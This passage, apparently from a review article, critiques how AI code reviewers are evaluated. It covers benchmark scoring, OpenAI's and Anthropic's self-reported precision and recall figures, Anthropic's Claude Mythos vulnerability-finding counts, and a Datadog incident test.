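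The rescaling also distorts some comparisons. One measure divides a model's Matthews correlation coefficient by its total cost in dollars and gives full marks at 100, but the highest observed value was 0.042. The measure accounts for 8 of the 65 available points in the head of AI's score, so every model with cost data loses about 12 points out of 100. The formula leaves the measure out for the four models without cost data, so they lose nothing. Removing it for all models would raise Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 68.4 to 78.0 and leave Qwen3-Coder-Plus at 68.0. Halder and colleagues describe the head of AI's scores as "remarkably stable" across models, but some of that stability comes from this measure.

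Letting models explore the project also lowered the engineering scores. Sonnet 4.6 fell from 73.9 to 43.9, and Halder and colleagues attribute such drops to higher cost and longer running times. A team that wants fewer false alarms like the "create_cache" one might accept the extra cost and time.

### What developers report about deployed reviewers

AI developers have published figures on AI code reviewers that they use themselves and sell to others. These companies are reporting on their own products, and they measure success by how programmers respond rather than by independent labels.

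Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex models. They accepted lower recall in return for higher precision, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × saving − checking cost − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

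Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. If a correct comment saves an hour, a comment is worth showing when it has more than a 15% chance of being correct. If a correct comment saves only 10 minutes, the threshold is 67%. A team could measure these times, unlike the SecLens weights, but this calculation also requires a calibrated probability. Trębacz and colleagues say that more computing time mostly improves calibration and reduces false alarms, but they give no calibration figures.

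Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. In a separate comparison, the share was 46% for code written entirely by Codex and 53% for code written by people. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives a much more favourable figure for the company's own reviewer, with engineers marking less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

The two companies' figures could describe equally good reviewers. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments, of which 53 lead to a change, one is marked incorrect and 46 get no response. OpenAI's measure would give 53% and Anthropic's 1%. Neither figure shows how many of the 46 were correct. Programmers may also ignore a correct comment about a minor issue, or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer.

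Both reports leave out the number of comments behind these percentages and the number of faults the reviewers missed. Anthropic's reviewer reported findings on 84% of changes with over 1,000 lines and on 31% of those with under 50, but some of the remaining changes may also have contained faults. Its agents filter out suspected false alarms before anyone sees them, and the announcement does not give the number removed.

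OpenAI did measure recall, but only on faults that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The test therefore excludes any fault that the earlier reviewer missed, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot assess new findings. On this set, the newer reviewer found a larger share of the known faults in human-written code than in code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model as that reviewer. *The Verification Stack* (2026), from OpenHands, a developer of coding agents, has a similar limitation. It bases recall on suggestions that programmers adopted, so a fault that neither the bot nor a human reviewer mentioned does not count as a miss.

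### Confirmed findings from Claude Mythos

The largest published count for a stronger model comes from Anthropic's search of open-source software, mainly with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) reports these totals as of 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
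| Known to be patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This is stronger evidence than a programmer's reaction to a comment, because the firms reproduced each problem. But Anthropic engaged the firms and publishes the counts, so the result is not fully independent. The confirmed findings also include duplicates of earlier reports and faults that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable but slower indicator.

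The 94.2% may not apply to the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to those it considers most severe. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the others are, to 99%, if all of them are. Maintainers have also received 3,225 findings without outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may include false alarms.

The backlog has grown as well. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reported that 21,119 candidates had not had outside review in May 2026, when 90.8% of the reviewed ones had been confirmed. The May count covered only Mythos Preview, while the November count includes other Claude models, so the difference between the two confirmation rates is not evidence that the model improved.

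A smaller check covered severity ratings. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). According to a summary by the vendor WaveSpeed, contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and matched its severity rating exactly in 89% of cases and within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had extrapolated from these 198 reports to thousands of severe vulnerabilities. A random sample of that size would estimate the 89% to within about five percentage points, so the sample's size is less of a problem than how Anthropic chose the reports. The agreement rate would also be less impressive if nearly all the reports had the same severity.

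Anthropic's 94.2% is far above the 21% of Claude Code's warnings that Codex accepted in the study by Li and colleagues. Mythos is a stronger model, but the projects, the selection of findings and the definition of a real fault also differ, so we cannot credit the gap to the model alone. Anthropic's counts also don't measure how many vulnerabilities Mythos missed, so the 6,009 confirmed findings could be most of the vulnerabilities in the projects it searched or a small fraction.

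A test at Datadog, a software company that OpenAI presents as a customer using Codex to review code, came closer to measuring misses. *AI Code Review at Scale*, a secondary account, reports that Datadog ran Codex on changes that had led to past incidents. Datadog's engineers judged that the feedback would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined. Codex gave no such help in the other 78% or so. This figure can't be taken as its miss rate on ordinary code, because these faults had already escaped Datadog's normal checks and the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they judged the feedback.
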